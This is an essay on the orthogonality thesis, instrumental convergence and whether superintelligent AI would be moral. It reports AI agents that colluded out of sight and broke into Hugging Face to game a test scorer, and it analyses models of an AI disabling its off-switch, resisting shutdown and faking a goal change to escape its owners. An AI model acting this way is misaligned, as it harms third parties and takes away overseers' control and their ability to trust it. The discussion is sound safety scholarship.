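Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) make the same accusation against optimists in *Why We Need Friendly AI*. Some people had suggested that an AI more intelligent than us would also be more moral, so we would have no right to object if it ignored our primitive values. Muehlhauser and Bostrom answer that a machine can search intelligently for plans to achieve any goal. They call the supposed connection between intelligence and morality "sheer anthropomorphism" and add that the connection doesn't hold even for humans, because some clever people are immoral and some unintelligent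 people are thoroughly decent.

If intelligence and decency don't go together in humans, someone who expects them to go together in a machine isn't copying human nature. In two of the OmegaAI experiments, people expected a leap in intelligence to improve the machine's morals more than a man's. If they were projecting anything, it may have been an ideal, such as the wise judge, rather than the people they know.

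Pinker's claim that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself" is very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Pinker infers that a clever machine need not want to conquer us, while Muehlhauser and Bostrom infer that it need not want to be good to us. If this shared premise is true, both inferences are sound, and we can't tell from a machine's intelligence alone whether it will treat us well or badly, so we would have to find out where its goals come from.

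### Must a machine be cold?

People can also go wrong by assuming that an AI will be like other machines, a mistake that *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) calls "mechanomorphism". Its example is Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him because chess requires intuition and imagination. The computer Deep Blue beat him in 1997 without intuition or imagination, at least not in any human form. It searched so many positions that it found moves a human would have needed imagination to find.

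Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligence to be disastrous, but they reject two common arguments for that conclusion. One is that AIs will turn on us in revenge for years of unpaid work, which assumes that they resent things as humans do. The other is that an AI will blindly carry on with its task until it has destroyed us, like a runaway lawnmower, without knowing that we wanted something else. A machine that could predict the world well enough to destroy us would know what we wanted, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it wouldn't care.

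People sometimes make both mistakes at once. In *The Matrix*, the machines are so cold and logical that human emotion disgusts them, but disgust is an emotion.

Thinking that a machine couldn't care about us because it is made of metal and silicon is also mechanomorphic. Deep Blue acted as if it wanted to win, though it had no passion for chess. A machine might similarly give great weight to our welfare, and reliably act on it, without feeling anything we would recognise as sympathy. People may disagree about whether to call that caring, but it would be much better for us than indifference.

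### Harm without hostility

Pinker asks why a superintelligent machine would want to take over the world if nobody had given it a lust for power. Believers in instrumental convergence reply that it wouldn't need one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to want the same means, such as resources and continued existence.

The argument starts with a machine that has a final goal and can plan. Whatever the goal is, the machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, and has more money, energy and computing power. A machine that plans well will take this into account, along with the fact that humans can switch it off and use resources it could use itself. If nothing else in its goals counts against harming them, it has a reason to stop them from interfering and to take what they have. Muehlhauser and Bostrom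 give the example of a machine whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, and which takes the resources we depend on to do it. An AI system found a proof in November 2026 without seizing any resources, but it was working with a mathematician and was not a superintelligence with a single goal.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave an even simpler example in a 2019 argument with LeCun and Zador, reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human.

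Suppose that the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, that the human will interfere with probability p, and that nothing else can go wrong. The robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and 1 if it presses it. The robot will therefore press the button even if p is one in a million. It does this because pressing raises its expected reward and has no downside, not because it hates the human or fears death.

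LeCun answered that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" not to give the robot a reason to avoid harming people, and compared leaving it out to building a car without brakes. We can add this reason to the example by subtracting a penalty, c, whenever the robot harms a human. The robot will then press the button only if p is greater than c, so with a penalty of 10 it will never harm anyone for a cup of coffee.

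But if we give the robot a more important job, worth V instead of 1, it will press the button whenever pV is greater than the penalty c. If V is 20,000 and the human has a one-in-a-thousand chance of interfering, pV is 20 and a penalty of 10 is no longer enough. The designers could make the penalty infinite, but a robot that must never take the slightest risk of harming someone couldn't drive to the shop. Good safeguards are possible, but they have to work for jobs much more important than the ones the designers tested.

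Zador made a different objection, that killing people is rarely the best way to get anything done, partly because they might fight back. He thought killing occurs to us so quickly because it is one of the main solutions humans use, which is the charge of anthropomorphism again. He said an omnipotent robot could instead put a force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid.

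Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the whole dispute depended on whether designers can give machines the right values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was unwilling to risk humanity on the other 0.1%. If Bengio was right, they disagreed more about how much danger is acceptable than about what machines are like.

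### What the Hugging Face agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the investigations that OpenAI and two outside groups published in August. METR, one of the outside groups, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been communicating with each other, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

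Many of these agents had cybersecurity tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded that their main motive for the attack seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing the answers.

This is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts. The agents thought that breaking in would help them pass, and they don't seem to have borne Hugging Face any ill will. Agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so they weren't confused about their instructions. But one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious, according to the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

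The incident is still a long way from a bid for world domination. Finding out how a test is marked is a narrow aim, like that of a student who breaks into an examiner's office. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents also tried to increase their general capabilities in case these proved useful, which is closer to what Bostrom had in mind. The evidence about motives is imperfect. It comes largely from what the agents wrote while reasoning, and the investigators had so many long transcripts that they relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools.

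### Is the frightening machine too stupid to be frightening?

Pinker had already replied to the idea of harm without hostility in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He called such scenarios "self-refuting" because they require humans who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can work out how to rewire brains but makes elementary mistakes about what people meant. He argued that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies several conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an optional extra that engineers might forget.

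His argument works well against the runaway lawnmower but less well against a machine that understands us and doesn't care, because a machine can balance our welfare against its other goals only if our welfare is one of its goals. The confidence trickster could skillfully weigh a widow's happiness against her savings, but he doesn't care whether she is happy.

The point about testing also looks weaker than it did in 2019, when Pinker wrote that no AI program had "made a move toward taking over the lab". The Hugging Face attack happened during a test run by one of the world's leading AI companies, and METR mentions that OpenAI's own infrastructure was later compromised as well. Pinker could fairly reply that technology normally becomes safe when engineers investigate accidents and fix their causes, as they did with cars and factories. This works as long as the early accidents are small enough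 for us to learn from them.

### Useful to have, but worth pursuing?

Some philosophers accept that power would be useful to a superintelligence but doubt that it would try to get much of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To show that AI will cause a catastrophe, we would have to show that machines will pursue power so single-mindedly that they permanently disempower humanity, not just that they will find power useful. Some misaligned machines clearly wouldn't do this, such as one Thorstad imagines whose only fault is that it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea.

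But Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has scruples. His example shows that a machine with scruples might not seize power, but it doesn't show that a machine would have any. He does offer some evidence that one might. When he asked GPT-4o, which was no longer among the best models, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused on sensible moral grounds. This is better evidence that the model understands morality than that it is motivated by it. The Hugging Face agents acted outside their task even though they could recognise that they were doing so.

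Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, tests the theory mathematically. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia and assumes that we know nothing about her goals, so he assigns a random value to every way the world could turn out. If Sia has only two options, such as seizing a power station or leaving it alone, she is equally likely to prefer either, because for every set of goals that favours seizing it, another favours leaving it alone. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses a similar device to define a convergent instrumental goal as roughly one that an agent with random goals would be likely to choose.

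Gallow finds that when Sia has three or more options, she is slightly biased towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain result is worth whatever that result is worth to her, which might be a great deal or very little. An act that is equally likely to lead to any of four results is worth their average, and averages tend to be less extreme. In Gallow's model, the spread of an act's possible values is proportional to the square root of the sum of its squared probabilities. This is 1 for the certain act and √(4 × (1/4)²), or 1/2, for the uncertain one. Sia picks whichever option is worth most to her, so she picks options with a wider spread more often. In one example with three options, the bias is small, and her chances of picking each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

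Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. Southan, Ward and Semler would dispute the first bias. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), they argue that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or greater intelligence. If Sia is very disruptive, for example, staying alive may leave more to chance than dying.

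Gallow then argues that the case for instrumental convergence is itself anthropomorphic. People usually defend the theory by thinking of a few goals, such as making paperclips, and noticing that more resources would help with each. But these are the goals that happen to occur to humans. If Sia's only goal were to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would have no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

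Gallow's result is a good reason not to expect every possible superintelligence to seek power, but it is weaker evidence about the ones companies are likely to build. Random goals include many that no company would train a machine to have. Companies want machines that can finish long, difficult projects, and time, money and computers are useful for those. Gallow accepts that training might make some desires more likely than others but sets this aside, and he recommends careful experiments over speculation.

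### Machines that learn from us

Many of these arguments assume that a machine starts without any human traits. That was reasonable in 2001, but today's language models learn by predicting enormous amounts of text, most of it written by people. A model that can predict how a jealous man will answer his rival has learned something about jealousy. LeCun and Zador would point out that natural selection never acted on the model, but it did shape the people who wrote the text.

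Yudkowsky came close to foreseeing this in a footnote. He thought a "fairly stupid AI" might punch back because it remembered people doing so in literature, but that it might just as easily try to strangle its attacker, or burst into tears and accuse him of not loving it any more.

Some of the Hugging Face agents sounded very human. One wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it discovered the others. Some risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for what they called the "collective". The agent that discovered the others may have been excited, or it may only have used the words an excited person would use. The sacrifices may have come from human writing about loyalty or from training that rewarded teamwork. We can't tell from the messages alone which explanation is right in either case.

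A model can also learn about a trait without having it, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. It has to be able to predict both kind and cruel characters, and developers then train it further to behave like some of them and not others. A machine that could learn to want revenge from human text could also learn to be sympathetic from it. So we can no longer dismiss hopes or fears about AI just because they involve a human trait.

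### Naming the process

A better test is to ask what process would put the trait into the machine. Someone who expects an overworked AI to take revenge needs to explain where its resentment would come from. One adequate explanation would be that it learned resentment from novels and its training rewarded it for acting resentfully, and researchers could look for evidence of that. Pointing to its intelligence and bad treatment isn't enough, because humans resent bad treatment for evolutionary reasons that don't apply to machines.

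Some traits arise only through a particular process. Yudkowsky thought that breeding an AI with a politician's self-serving beliefs would take a society of AIs that could cooperate, compete and lie, and whose lies showed in something like facial expressions. Nobody is likely to create those conditions by accident. A machine needs much less to resist being switched off. If it can plan and has an unfinished goal, it already has a reason to resist.

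Training can also produce traits that nobody would guess from human nature. Thorstad describes an AI that lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, and learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was trained to open chests with keys, but where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. These were simple systems, and Thorstad doubts that a model trained on most of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes. But the examples show that training can give a machine a goal that is neither human nor what its makers intended.

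Learning from human text alone doesn't explain why a machine would have a particular human trait, because human text contains every trait that people have written about. We also need to know why training would strengthen that trait and not its opposite. For example, developers reward chatbots for being helpful, which explains why chatbots act helpfully. These rewards don't yet explain why a chatbot would care about the people it helps, since rewards can produce good behavior without care, as when a shopkeeper gives correct change only because customers count it.

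Some people expect a more intelligent machine to be kinder simply because it is more intelligent. They could be right only if thinking well enough can change what a mind wants for its own sake.

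## Can any level of intelligence serve any goal?

If the orthogonality thesis is true, a mind can become far better at thinking without changing what it wants for its own sake. Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal axes meet at a right angle, like the north-south and east-west lines on a map, where knowing how far north a town is doesn't tell you how far east it is. Bostrom then states the thesis more cautiously, saying that in principle a mind of more or less any intelligence could have more or less any final goal.

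Bostrom uses "intelligence" in the narrow sense here. Danaher (2014), in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, compares this to how economists think about rationality. Economists ask whether someone acts consistently on her desires, not whether those desires are sensible, so a person who mostly wants to count blades of grass can still be rational.

The phrase "more or less" allows for some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, went further and wrote that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, twenty years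 to check what they are. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal. That includes making paperclips, because the goal is simple and doesn't refer to the agent's intelligence.

The thesis also has weaker and stronger versions. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, asks us to imagine aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We could plan how to make many paperclips without special difficulty, and we would still take care of needs such as eating. The weak version is that some possible agent would do the same planning without pay, because it wants paperclips for their own sake. The strong version is that such an agent needn't be twisted or inefficient, and could plan at least as well as we would for the money. Neither version applies to goals that nobody could achieve, such as making the number of apples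 on a table both odd and even.

### What the thesis does not claim

The thesis doesn't imply that a superintelligence's goals would be random. If competent designers set out to build a machine that fights malaria, we can predict that it will do so, and Bostrom adds that a more intelligent machine would be more resourceful about it. Yudkowsky concludes from the thesis that people could build a kind AI but could also fail, and that an AI that turned out badly would not decide to be kind by itself.

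The thesis is only about what is possible, so it also doesn't imply that intelligence and goodness are uncorrelated. The essay *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* argues that people defend this modest claim but then rely on a much bolder one, that we should expect almost no relationship between intelligence and motivation. This makes hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments show. Bostrom's wording may encourage the mistake, since "freely vary" sounds like a description of the minds we will actually meet.

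Finally, the thesis is compatible with moral realism. Suppose killing people is wrong whatever anyone thinks. A paperclip machine might still kill them, but Yudkowsky points out that it wouldn't be disagreeing with us about the value of human life. It would only be calculating which action leads to the most paperclips, which is a factual question. We therefore couldn't learn anything about right and wrong from what it does. Some philosophers think a mind that fully understood moral facts would have to act on them, but that is a separate dispute.

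### A planner with three plans

The main argument for the thesis is that a mind can use the same planning methods for very different goals. Imagine a machine that advises a poor country that can afford only one project. The machine estimates each project's chance of success, multiplies it by the value of the result, and recommends the project with the highest score. Its designers have told it to value saving lives.

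| Project | Chance of success | Lives saved if it succeeds | Score in lives | Paperclips made if it succeeds | Score in paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 80% | 500 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Factory | 90% | 0 | 0 | 40 million | 36 million |
| Road | 50% | 700 | 350 | 60 million | 30 million |

The road would let patients reach a distant hospital and trucks reach an iron mine. The machine recommends the clinic because it has the highest score in lives, 400. If someone replaces "lives saved" with "paperclips made" and changes nothing else, the machine uses the same chances of success and does the same multiplication, but recommends the factory.

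The paperclip machine is no worse at planning than the life-saving one. A planner that ignored the chances of success would have picked the road in both cases, because the road has the largest possible payoff for both goals. Both machines avoid this mistake.

Suppose both machines become more intelligent, and better engineering knowledge shows them how to build the road with a 70% chance of success instead of 50%. The road now scores 490 lives or 42 million paperclips, so both machines recommend it. The improvement changed their plans, but their goals are still as different as before. If we put a minus sign in front of the lives, the machine that counts them would use all its skill to find the project that saved the fewest people.

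This example shows that intelligence and goals can vary independently in a machine that stores its goal separately from its ability to plan. Armstrong says the thesis is "trivially true" for such machines. But humans and neural networks have no separate list of values that someone could replace, so he needed other arguments for them.

### From possible minds to minds we could build

Armstrong argues in three steps. He first tries to show that highly intelligent agents with almost any goal could exist. Computer scientists have described an ideal agent called AIXI, which would be extremely good at earning whatever reward its designers chose. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would need unlimited computing power. But Armstrong imagines asking a similarly impossible agent to design a smaller one that could exist in our universe and would pursue the same goal. If it succeeded, a highly intelligent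 agent with that goal could exist.

Someone who denies the thesis could answer that even this designer would fail for some goals. Armstrong replies that this is an extraordinary thing to believe. It would mean that a human society with a million years and huge resources could never design an efficient machine with such a goal, even if the society faced destruction for failing, and that a rich and determined society could not pursue the goal effectively itself. We know of nothing about paperclips that would make this true. The thought experiment shows how much someone has to believe to be sure that the designer would fail, though it doesn't prove that the designer would succeed.

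Armstrong next argues that humans could build such agents, at least at a human level of intelligence. He assumes that if we could build human-level AI at all, we could give it any goal that a human has had, for instance by copying that person's brain. Those goals already vary widely, since humans have included saints, serial killers and what he calls "instinctive accountants".

Armstrong extends the range of possible goals by noting that people work hard for goals they don't share. With a gun to your head, you might solve equations or walk dogs as well as you could, and the gun wouldn't make you any less intelligent. He proposes combining the roles of gunman and victim in one machine. One part would check whether the machine was making paperclips and punish the planning part if it wasn't. The planning part might care only about surviving, but the machine as a whole would act as if it wanted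 paperclips.

A clever victim might defeat this design by tricking the gunman or taking the gun. Armstrong accepts that overseers might not be able to control a machine fantastically more intelligent than themselves. He also suggests that the victim would soon come to share the gunman's goals, as hostages sometimes do, but a machine might not react like a hostage.

The last step extends the result to superintelligences that humans, or their machines, might build. Armstrong argues against the view that all such superintelligences would end up with the same few goals, and against the weaker view that some kinds of goal would be out of reach. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because a builder who wanted paperclips would do everything possible to stop the new machine from drifting towards other goals. He quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started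 feeding the hungry.

Builders can try hard to give a machine a particular goal and still fail, but Armstrong points out that failure could leave the machine with any of many different goals. Someone who expects every failed attempt at a paperclip machine to produce a benevolent one needs to explain why they would all turn out that way.

His other argument concerns an "Oracle", a superintelligence that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If we connected an Oracle to an ordinary human-level machine whose goal is to make paperclips, the machine could describe its options, ask how many paperclips each would produce, and pick the best. Together they would amount to a superintelligence with the same goal. To reject this argument, we would have to think that nobody could build an Oracle or that it would refuse to answer some questions. It might refuse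 if it had morals of its own, but then we would need to explain why a machine must have morals to be good at prediction.

Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines we could build. He thinks his arguments make the thesis more likely, but that they are weaker against the view that some goals are out of reach. For people who design AI, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that they can't rely on high intelligence to produce good goals.

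### Would it choose better goals?

A machine that starts with a bad goal might not replace it with a better one if it judges the change by its current goal. Suppose a paperclip machine can make 10 million paperclips a year and expects to run for 50 years. Someone invites it to adopt moral goals. The machine correctly predicts that if it did, it would spend most of its time running hospitals and make only the one million paperclips a year that people need. It would then make 50 million paperclips over its lifetime instead of 500 million, so its current goal gives it a reason to refuse.

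The machine has to choose between these futures using the goal it has now. It will make 500 million paperclips if it keeps that goal, but only 50 million if it adopts moral goals. It may also correctly predict that its hospitals would save 100,000 lives, but its current goal counts only paperclips, so the lives don't affect its choice. A more intelligent machine would estimate these numbers more accurately and still keep its current goal.

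The same reasoning can protect good goals. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi would refuse, because he doesn't want people to die and knows he would kill some if he took the pill. A benevolent superintelligence would have a similar reason to stay benevolent.

Sometimes a machine can serve its present goal best by giving it up. Häggström describes a paperclip machine captured by a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems. The captor threatens to smash the machine and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the same goal. If the machine complies, the captor will maintain a pile of 10^17 paperclips as big as the Swedish mountain Kebnekaise. The machine agrees because complying will leave more paperclips than refusing.

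Suppose the machine in the earlier example also faces a threat, a 95% chance that its owners will scrap it at once if it refuses moral goals. It can now expect only 25 million paperclips if it refuses (5% of 500 million), but 50 million if it changes its goals, so it should change them unless it can fake the change. If its owners would scrap it only when they caught it lying, faking would be the better plan as long as it had more than a 10% chance of getting away with it.

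Bostrom lists other reasons for a machine to change its final goals. It might start to value keeping promises for its own sake, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might drop part of a complicated goal that took up a lot of memory and hardly ever made a difference. Or it might already have a final goal about its own character, such as becoming compassionate. That goal would give it a reason to become benevolent, but wouldn't explain why it wanted to be compassionate in the first place. Humans often let their values drift, and Bostrom suggests that this may be because we don't know exactly what our values are.

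Some philosophers doubt that a rational agent has to keep its goals. A discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* on the forum LessWrong includes an example. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days, and she knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and leaves the wall half finished the next morning. It is hard to say when she was irrational, because on the first day she was doing what her goal required, and by the second she no longer wanted a blue wall.

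A critic answers that Marian was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and knew that her decision would prevent one. This seems right if her goal was for the wall to be blue, and not just to paint for as long as she felt like it. One of the philosophers who wrote the paper replies in the discussion that the argument has a "narrow target". There may be other reasons to expect a superintelligence to keep its goals, but he denies that rationality about means is enough to require it.

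Whether a machine would accept moral goals depends partly on how it evaluates the future. The paperclip machine judged every future year by the goal it had when it made the choice. A machine that judged each year by the goal it would have that year would have no reason to reject moral goals or to prefer them. Another commenter notes that it would want to give itself a goal that was very easy to achieve.

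### Does the argument for danger use one word in two senses?

Müller and Cannon think the argument that AI threatens human survival uses "intelligence" in two different senses. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first premise is about intelligence in the wide sense, while the second is true only in the narrow sense. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises.

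They also consider using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. With the wide sense, the second premise becomes doubtful, because humans do reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. With the narrow sense, they doubt that the machine would get out of control, because their Go-playing program would first have to consider things beyond the game. They think it would be arbitrary to suppose that a program able to do this couldn't also realise that "some goals are better than others".

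Häggström replies that a machine could consider this thought without coming to believe it. A more intelligent mind isn't more likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence also helps a mind reject false ideas. Suppose the Go machine considers the claim that keeping promises is better than breaking them, all else being equal. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim is false, and an intelligent machine will reject it.

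That answer works only if "better" has no meaning that applies to everyone, whatever their goals. Häggström admits that his defence would mostly fail if there are moral facts that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and obey. He also admits that the defence is somewhat circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the paperclip machine couldn't discover a better goal and switch to it, he answered that its final goal would then never have been just to make paperclips. This reply assumes that a very intelligent machine can have such a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to show.

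Still, the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary seems fairly natural. To plan well, a machine needs many facts about the world, such as that it can't win while it is switched off. Whether winning is worthwhile is a different sort of question, and the machine can plan well without considering it. A bank robber has to think about much more than the vault, including alarms, police and getaway cars, but he doesn't have to wonder whether robbery is worthwhile. Müller and Cannon grant that very capable machines with only narrow intelligence could do great damage, perhaps even cause a catastrophe. People who worry about paperclip machines could accept most of that and disagree only about what to call the machines.

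### Did knowledge and values grow up together?

A more recent objection comes from biology. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that knowledge and values evolved together in animals because both helped them survive. When an animal spits out a bitter berry, it is judging the berry bad and in effect predicting that it may be poisonous. When it looks around, it notices dangers and opportunities and ignores most of the background. So an animal doesn't first build a neutral picture of the world and then decide what it wants.

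Heylighen thinks any intelligence needs values to work out what is relevant. With about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, chess allows roughly 30^60, or 4 × 10^88, different games. That is more than the number of particles in the universe, so no computer could examine them all. The real world has far more possibilities. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would have to consider every possible obstacle, including termites, hurricanes and nesting birds, and every way of dealing with each one. This is a version of the frame problem in AI, and Heylighen believes no machine devoted to a single goal could solve it.

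Heylighen argues that language models avoid the problem by predicting which words would plausibly come next, based on what people have written. People's writing reflects their values as well as their knowledge, so the models learn both together. He says there is zero probability that a model asked to design a paperclip factory would suggest human flesh as a raw material.

Heylighen is probably right that a mind needs some way to ignore most of what it could think about. But it can do this by learning what is relevant to its own goal, without caring about anyone. The program AlphaZero used the same method to learn chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. It learned which moves deserved attention by trying to win, and never had to examine 10^88 games. Heylighen could fairly object that games are much simpler than the real world. But the people in Yudkowsky's example, whom aliens pay to make paperclips,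 would be working in the real world, and worries about termites wouldn't paralyse them. A dangerous machine would also need to remove only enough obstacles to succeed.

Even if intelligence always comes with values, they may not be kind ones. A tiger's knowledge and values evolved together, as ours did, and it is very good at judging what matters about a deer for the purpose of eating it. The values that help a mind survive or finish its tasks could easily leave out our welfare.

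Heylighen's argument about language models is stronger, because it gives a reason why they in particular might share our values. But putting the probability at zero is too confident. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also learned from human writing, yet they broke into another company's computers to pass a test. After models learn to predict text, developers also train them to complete difficult tasks, which could give them goals that no ordinary author would find plausible.

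### What if intelligence isn't one thing?

The technology writer Kevin Kelly makes a more basic objection, that minds don't have levels of intelligence. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, describes intelligence as a mixture of many kinds of thinking. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but it can't do most of what we find easy. Kelly says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, and if he is right, then intelligence can't be one of Bostrom's two axes.

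The thesis can hold without a single scale of intelligence. Häggström counts one mind as more intelligent than another if it is better at some kinds of thinking and worse at none. This rule can't rank a squirrel against a gorilla, but it can rank some minds. We don't need a general measure of athletic ability to see that a decathlete who beats us in all ten events is the better athlete. A superintelligence, by definition, would beat the best humans in nearly every field.

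Kelly doubts that any such machine will exist, because engineers always face trade-offs and a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialised one. But a general machine would only have to be better than us, not better than every specialised machine. Heylighen notes that people can now discuss almost any subject with a single language model, which they couldn't do when Kelly was writing in 2017. That breadth makes Kelly's doubts less convincing than they were then, though it doesn't prove that one machine will surpass us at everything.

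If Kelly is right that intelligence has many parts, power without goodness may be easier to imagine. A machine could be brilliant at chemistry and military strategy but understand almost nothing about grief. People who expect a superintelligence to be kind often assume that all its abilities would grow together.

### From possible to likely

Human minds are a small group among all possible minds. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill, who seem very different to us but had nearly identical brains. A machine could differ from both of them far more than they differed from each other. Most possible minds have strange goals, but that doesn't mean a superintelligence would almost certainly have them, because AI developers don't choose minds at random. Novelists don't choose letters at random either, so we don't expect to find gibberish in a novel, even though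 most possible strings of letters are gibberish.

The thesis therefore doesn't settle what a given training process will produce. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* describes it as the claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare, the moral good or an aversion to power.

Some critics accept that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible but think competition would make it rare. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) argues that keeping such a narrow goal would take a machine extra work as its understanding of the world changed. If it came to think about matter in a completely new way, it would have to keep working out what still counted as a paperclip. Rivals that valued intelligence and new options for their own sake wouldn't have this burden, so they would tend to win. The essay doesn't predict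 that the winners would be kind. It says the paperclip machine reflects a human tendency to "staple omnipotence onto pettiness when making up gods".

The essay has no experiments to support this prediction, and a commenter objects that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. The essay also concedes that a machine with a petty goal might defeat its rivals early and prevent further competition.

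A third possibility lies between the view that almost any goal could last and the view that all intelligent minds would end up with the same one. Häggström, who credits the idea to Armstrong, suggests that a superintelligence's goals might change until they settled into one of a limited number of stable states. Its makers could then try to start it close to a good one. But according to Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Paul Christiano has said there is a significant chance that only some goals would remain stable in a powerful machine that reflects on itself, and that these might not include any that are friendly to humans.

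Danaher thinks we should proceed for now as if the thesis were true, given this uncertainty and how much is at stake. That is sensible advice for people who build AI, but it doesn't help anyone predict what they will build, just as designing a bridge to withstand a terrible storm doesn't help anyone forecast the weather.

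## Would a mind that knew what is right also do it?

People who think a superintelligence could devote itself to making paperclips can accept that it would understand ethics, as long as it could know what is right and not care. But some philosophers think this is impossible, because part of understanding that an act is wrong is wanting not to do it. If they are right, a mind couldn't gain superhuman moral competence without also gaining some moral motivation.

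### Socrates, Hume and Kant

In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody knowingly chooses the worse of two options. Most people, he says, think pleasure or fear can overpower knowledge. Socrates thinks people who give in to pleasure have misjudged it, because a nearby pleasure looks bigger than a distant pain, just as a nearby tree looks taller than a distant one. On his account, a man orders another drink because he underestimates tomorrow's hangover, and he would stop if he judged it correctly.

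A superintelligence would presumably be very good at this kind of measurement, but Socrates is talking here about the drinker's own pleasures and pains. Even if people always do what they know is best for themselves, they might not do what they know is best for a stranger. A paperclip machine that measured perfectly would never choose a thousand paperclips today over a million tomorrow, but it could still ignore everyone's welfare.

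David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason can't move anyone to act by itself. You can use reason to work out that a mushroom is poisonous, but this will stop you from eating it only if you want to stay alive. He wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger. Hume didn't think people were like this, because we naturally feel some sympathy for others. But a mind without sympathy could reason perfectly and still have that preference.

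Immanuel Kant disagreed. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that the moral law applies to every rational being, human or not. We experience it as something we "ought" to obey because our inclinations pull the other way, whereas a perfectly rational will would always follow it. Kant meant a will that reason governs completely, which a being could lack even if it reasoned well. Ten years later, he wrote that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent enough. The devils would keep the law out of self-interest, so their benevolence would be only instrumental.

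### Three premises

The modern version of the argument has three premises.

1. There are moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks of them.
2. A superintelligence would know these truths.
3. Anyone who knows that an act is right is moved to do it.

If all three premises are true, a superintelligence will be moved to do what is right. The first premise is moral realism, and the third is a form of motivational internalism. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) raises moral realism as one of several possible weaknesses in Bostrom's theory but finds none of these criticisms conclusive. His later reply to Müller and Cannon calls the three premises together the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

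The first two premises aren't enough without the third. Häggström imagines a superintelligent Go program learning that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments. It could accept this and answer, "Yes, but so what", because it cares only about winning at Go.

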